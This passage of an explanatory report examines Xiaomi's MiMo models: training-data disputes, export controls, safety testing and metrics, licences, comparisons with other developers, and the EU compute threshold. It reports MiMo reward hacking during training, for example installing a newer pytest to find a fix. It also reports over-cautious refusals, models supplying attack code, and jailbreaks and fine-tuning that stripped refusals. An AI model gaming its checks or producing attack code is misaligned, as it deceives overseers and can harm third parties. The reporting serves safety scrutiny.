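If Anthropic is right, Xiaomi's technical disclosures have a serious gap. The V2.6 report gives the number of attempts the model made and the cost of each stage of RL, but readers might wrongly credit the method with abilities that came from Claude. The charge is especially relevant to a stage that Leiphone describes, which follows the main RL run and covers tasks with no reliable automatic grader. Xiaomi takes a recorded attempt by a "teacher" model or an existing worked example, cuts it off partway through and has the new model continue from there, so that it can practise an important decision at step 40 without repeating the first 39 steps. Nothing in the charge shows that any of those recordings came from Claude, but outsiders would need to know who or what produced them to rule it out.

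Users have a separate grievance. Someone who tried Hunter Alpha despite OpenRouter's warning about logging could reasonably have expected the provider to train on the prompts, but not to send them to another company. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and Xiaomi could not remove a customer's details from weights people had already downloaded.

The 7,000 tasks Xiaomi published are a partial exception to this secrecy, because anyone can search them for private code or personal details, which outsiders cannot do with the data it kept. Anthropic says that Claude helped to rebuild developers' environments from saved sessions, but does not say that any of these environments became public tasks.

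Businesses that build on MiMo also face legal uncertainty. Anthropic's terms of service bind its own customers, and it is not obvious how they could bind anyone else who downloads a MiMo model. If a court decided that they did, the disclaimer in the MIT License would protect Xiaomi but not the downloader.

### China's draft export controls

Export controls that the Chinese government proposed on 16 October 2026 could affect whether Xiaomi publishes its next model in the same way. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. This exemption should cover the V2.6 weights. New open-source exports of listed technologies would need a licence, but the procedure would be simplified.

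The draft does not cover foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If one of Xiaomi's future models falls under the controls, the company could sell access to it abroad more easily than it could publish the weights. The effect depends on what the final list includes, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

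## Safety documentation and usage policies compared with other developers

Xiaomi has published far more about how it trains MiMo models than about how they respond to harmful requests. The fullest account of those responses is a short web page, the *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report*. Xiaomi dated it only "2025" and called the tested model just "MiMo". The model was probably MiMo-V2-Flash, released on 16 December 2025.

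### The 2025 safety report

Xiaomi gave the same 500 scenarios to MiMo and two rivals that it called Comparison Model-1 and Comparison Model-2. Some scenarios disguised a harmful request as role-play, an academic question or a system tool. Xiaomi reported three measures:

- The safety violation rate is how often a model broke a fixed safety rule, for example by writing working attack code.
- The intent satisfaction rate is how often it met the user's reasonable needs, while still refusing what it should refuse.
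- The "experience tax" is how often the model's caution got in the way, through lectures, false refusals or needless steps.

A model that refused everything would have a perfect violation rate and be useless, so the three only make sense together.

MiMo had the lowest violation rate, at 15.2%, against 25.5% for Model-1. It satisfied users' intent 73.5% of the time, behind Model-2's 78.4%, and it obstructed users more than either rival. Xiaomi deserves some credit for publishing the obstruction result. It also published an example in which every model, including MiMo, supplied usable attack code when asked how a malicious user could turn an anti-phishing browser extension into a phishing tool.

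MiMo's 15.2% doesn't necessarily mean that it helped with 76 of the 500 requests. Model-1's 25.5% cannot come from one pass-or-fail verdict per scenario, because 127 failures out of 500 would be 25.4% and 128 would be 25.6%. Xiaomi must have divided by something else, perhaps the number of safety rules it checked.

Xiaomi also gave each answer an overall score and deducted 90% of it for a safety violation, so an answer worth 80 points fell to 8. Because the deduction is proportional, a polished harmful answer still scores higher than a clumsy harmful one.

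The page is careless in places. Xiaomi describes two rivals but refers to "all 4 models", and promises eight categories of threat but lists seven. In one example, it says MiMo and Model-2 spotted a malicious request, then says all the models missed it. The seven categories do not include biological or chemical weapons, a central concern of Western developers' safety tests.

Xiaomi describes the test as "fair and reproducible", but it hasn't published the prompts, the grading rules or the rivals' names, so nobody outside the company can reproduce it. It also doesn't say whether people or an AI model judged the answers. The missing names matter most, because a developer that chooses its own rivals can choose weak or outdated ones. The report is better evidence of MiMo's weaknesses, which Xiaomi had no reason to invent, than of its lead over the rivals.

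### Safety in the model cards and technical reports

Xiaomi's release log, which runs to 2 June 2026, contains no safety reports or safety tests. The nearest thing is a measure of reliability, the "non-hallucination rate" on one test of factual knowledge. V2-Flash's rate rose from 9% to 52% after its February 2026 update, while its accuracy fell from 27 to 19. The updated model apparently responded more often that it did not know an answer.

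What Xiaomi calls "the full model card" for V2.5-Pro covers benchmarks, design and deployment. Xiaomi mentions safety there only as one of the subjects it trained specialist "teacher" models in. The card for *MiMo-V2.5-DFlash*, another MIT-licensed release, was empty in July 2026.

According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, that training used an AI judge to score the model's answers against written criteria and reference answers, and RL then favoured the answers that scored well.

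The final model can lose skills when it learns from its teachers. In Xiaomi's comparison, it scored 0.2 points higher than the best teacher on a mathematics test but 6.3 points lower on a web-search test. None of the 12 tests in the comparison measures safety, so readers can't tell how much of the safety teacher's behaviour the final model kept.

The V2.6 report is much longer but also includes no evaluation of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Xiaomi divides its evaluations into coding, cybersecurity, general agent work and visual work.

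### Reward hacking

Xiaomi has been more forthcoming about reward hacking, or cheating to score well. An appendix to the V2-Flash report describes a flaw in SWE-Bench, a test of how well models repair real software. Some of its environments contained later versions of the code, so a model could look up the repair. Xiaomi wrote that it had fixed the problem and "repeatedly" confirmed that its model did not cheat. But the appendix's chart of cheating attempts covers Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, so it does not support the statement about MiMo.

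By V2.6, Xiaomi admitted that early experiments had shown "a tendency toward reward hacking in MiMo". It published examples that included the model's reasoning. In one, MiMo had to repair an import bug in an old version of pytest, a software testing tool. It installed a newer version and read the source code to check whether it contained the fix.

Xiaomi's countermeasures were fairly thorough:

1. It added training examples in which MiMo recognises such a shortcut, corrects its reasoning and returns to the task.
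2. It removed leftover solutions from the task environments and blocked access to the network.
3. It had a "hack agent" search for further ways to cheat, repaired what the agent found, and repeated this until the agent found nothing more.
4. It kept checking attempts during training and gave confirmed cheats a reward of zero.

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run, but with about 750,000 attempts, that could still mean nearly 15,000 cases, not counting any the graders missed. This is useful safety information for anyone who plans to let MiMo work unsupervised, since a model that looks for forbidden shortcuts in training may do so elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether MiMo would help a criminal.

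### Cybersecurity training

That question matters more for V2.6 because Xiaomi deliberately trained the model in skills that attackers use. In about 4% of the RL tasks, the model received a program with a known vulnerability and had to create an input that triggered it. Xiaomi calls this a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies exploit development. Defenders need it too, for example when confirming that a reported bug is real.

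The scores rose sharply from V2.5-Pro. These are Xiaomi's own results:

| Test | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known vulnerabilities) | 40.0 | 94.0 | Not given |
| SEC Bench Pro (reproducing complex vulnerabilities) | 17.7 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitGym (developing exploits) | 0.2 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench (completing stages of an exploit) | 16.6 | 47.9 | 78.5 |

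V2.6-Pro is still well behind OpenAI's closed model at turning a bug into a working attack. But OpenAI can monitor its users and close their accounts, whereas Xiaomi can't do this to people who download its weights. The report includes these scores but does not explain, as it should, why Xiaomi considered the weights safe to publish.

Xiaomi sometimes documents problems after a release. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Xiaomi published a technical post on 27 September about V2.6 making the same tool call more than once in a single response. Xiaomi had replaced the hosted service two days earlier without changing the models' names, but it gave the exact time of the switch, so developers can work out which version produced a particular result. Xiaomi measured only exact repeats within one response, so it missed calls repeated across several turns.

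### The rules for users

The rules for a MiMo user depend on where the model runs. Someone who downloads the weights has only the MIT License to follow, and it does not restrict use. Xiaomi also does not receive their prompts, so it could not spot misuse even if the licence prohibited it.

Xiaomi's terms of service and privacy policy apply to its hosted API, and Xiaomi can refuse to serve a customer who breaks the terms. If another company hosts MiMo, that company's rules apply instead. A customer Xiaomi bans can therefore switch to another host or run the same model privately.

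OpenAI's gpt-oss models have almost as few restrictions. They come with the Apache 2.0 licence and a very short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds a condition to the MIT terms that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

### How other developers document safety

DeepSeek is a good comparison because it also publishes large models under the MIT License. It released a safety report on its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek compared R1 with named rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on public test sets, and gave results with and without the filters on its hosted service. R1 was safer with the filters, which do not come with the downloadable weights.

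Moonshot tested Kimi K2 in 2025 against named DeepSeek and Qwen models, using Promptfoo, a public tool that generates attacks. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, reported GLM-4.5's score on SafetyBench, a public set of multiple-choice questions. SafetyBench is a shallow test because a model can choose the safe answer and still write malware on request. Xiaomi's design was better in that respect because it assessed full answers and measured excessive caution, but outsiders can check the other companies' results more easily.

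Chinese developers probably have more safety test results than they publish. China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Companies use such tests when they register public services with regulators, but they don't have to publish the results.

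The large American developers also have risk frameworks. These name dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and commit the developer to certain safeguards once a model has them. Xiaomi mentions no such framework in its safety report or on the V2.5-Pro card. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before MiMo existed, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them.

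Outside testing also differs. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in some cases before release. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page gives independent scores for the model, but its main index combines ten tests of ability and knowledge, none of which measures refusals or misuse.

| Developer | Licence limits on using the weights | Hosted service | Published safety tests | Risk framework | Example of outside testing |
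|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | None (MIT) | Own terms and privacy policy | One test against unnamed rivals, 2025 | Not mentioned in the safety report or on the V2.5-Pro card | Artificial Analysis, on capability |
| DeepSeek | None for R1 (MIT) | Own terms | R1 against named rivals, 2025 | No pledge at Seoul | US government, on safety, 2025 |
| Alibaba | None for Qwen3 (Apache 2.0) | Alibaba Cloud's terms | Qwen3Guard, a filter for unsafe text, 2025 | No pledge at Seoul | Artificial Analysis, on capability |
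| Z.ai | None for GLM-4.5 (MIT) | Own terms | GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, 2025 | Pledged one at Seoul | Artificial Analysis, on capability |
| Moonshot | Large products must name Kimi K2 | Own terms | Kimi K2 against named rivals, 2025 | No pledge at Seoul | Artificial Analysis, on capability |
| OpenAI, closed models | Weights not released | Usage policies | System cards | Preparedness Framework | UK AISI |
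| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Users must obey the law | Set by each host | Model card with misuse tests, 2025 | Preparedness Framework | Outside experts reviewed the misuse tests |
| Anthropic | Weights not released | Usage policy | System cards | Responsible Scaling Policy | UK AISI |
| Google, Gemini | Weights not released | Prohibited use policy | Model cards and risk reports | Frontier Safety Framework | UK AISI |

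Safety documentation differs more clearly between Chinese and American companies than between open and closed models. OpenAI, for example, published its gpt-oss weights under a licence nearly as permissive as Xiaomi's and still tested the models under its risk framework.

### Whether open weights need more documentation

People who want more documentation for open weights argue that a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and that users can remove its safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it without the developer's service.

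The argument for requiring less documentation from open-weight developers is that outsiders can examine their models directly. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, which did not require DeepSeek's cooperation. It found that one version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Heavy documentation requirements might also lead companies to keep their weights private, which would make this kind of check harder.

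Outside testing is valuable, but it happens too late to prevent a release, and only if someone chooses to do it. Most outsiders would have to rent access to a model as large as V2.6-Pro, so they couldn't be sure they were testing it without filters added by the host.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of document. A refusal rate like Xiaomi's 15.2% describes the model as released and becomes irrelevant once someone retrains it. Open-weight developers would do more good by testing what their models can do without safeguards. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks before it decided to release the model. Xiaomi has published cybersecurity scores that partly serve this purpose, but nothing comparable for biology.

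### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs. A standard estimate multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Each parameter needs roughly two operations per token to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. For pre-training, this gives:

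- V2.5-Pro: 6 × 42 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24
- V2.6-Pro: 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

Both are below the threshold, V2.6-Pro by about a quarter. Its much-publicised RL run adds little to its total computation. The run had thirty steps of at most 3.7 billion tokens each, or at most 111 billion tokens in all. Updating the model on that many tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.4% of the pre-training figure. Generating and grading the attempts took more, but the total for RL is probably not much above 1% of pre-training.

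The larger uncertainty is the stage between pre-training and RL, because Xiaomi does not give its size. That stage alone would have needed about 9.7 trillion tokens, nearly a third as many as pre-training, to take V2.6-Pro over the threshold, which seems unlikely. But the EU also counts computing used to produce synthetic training data, so Xiaomi's published figures are not enough to be certain. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's abilities or reach great enough.

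Below the threshold, openly licensed models get a partial exemption. Their developers do not have to prepare the technical file that regulators can request or the documentation for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The exemption would not cover V2-Pro either, which Xiaomi sold without publishing the weights.

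The training summary is the most demanding of the remaining duties for Xiaomi, which discloses little about its data. In the Commission's template, large developers are expected to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. In the V2.6 report, Xiaomi describes its text sources in the same general terms as it did for V2-Flash.
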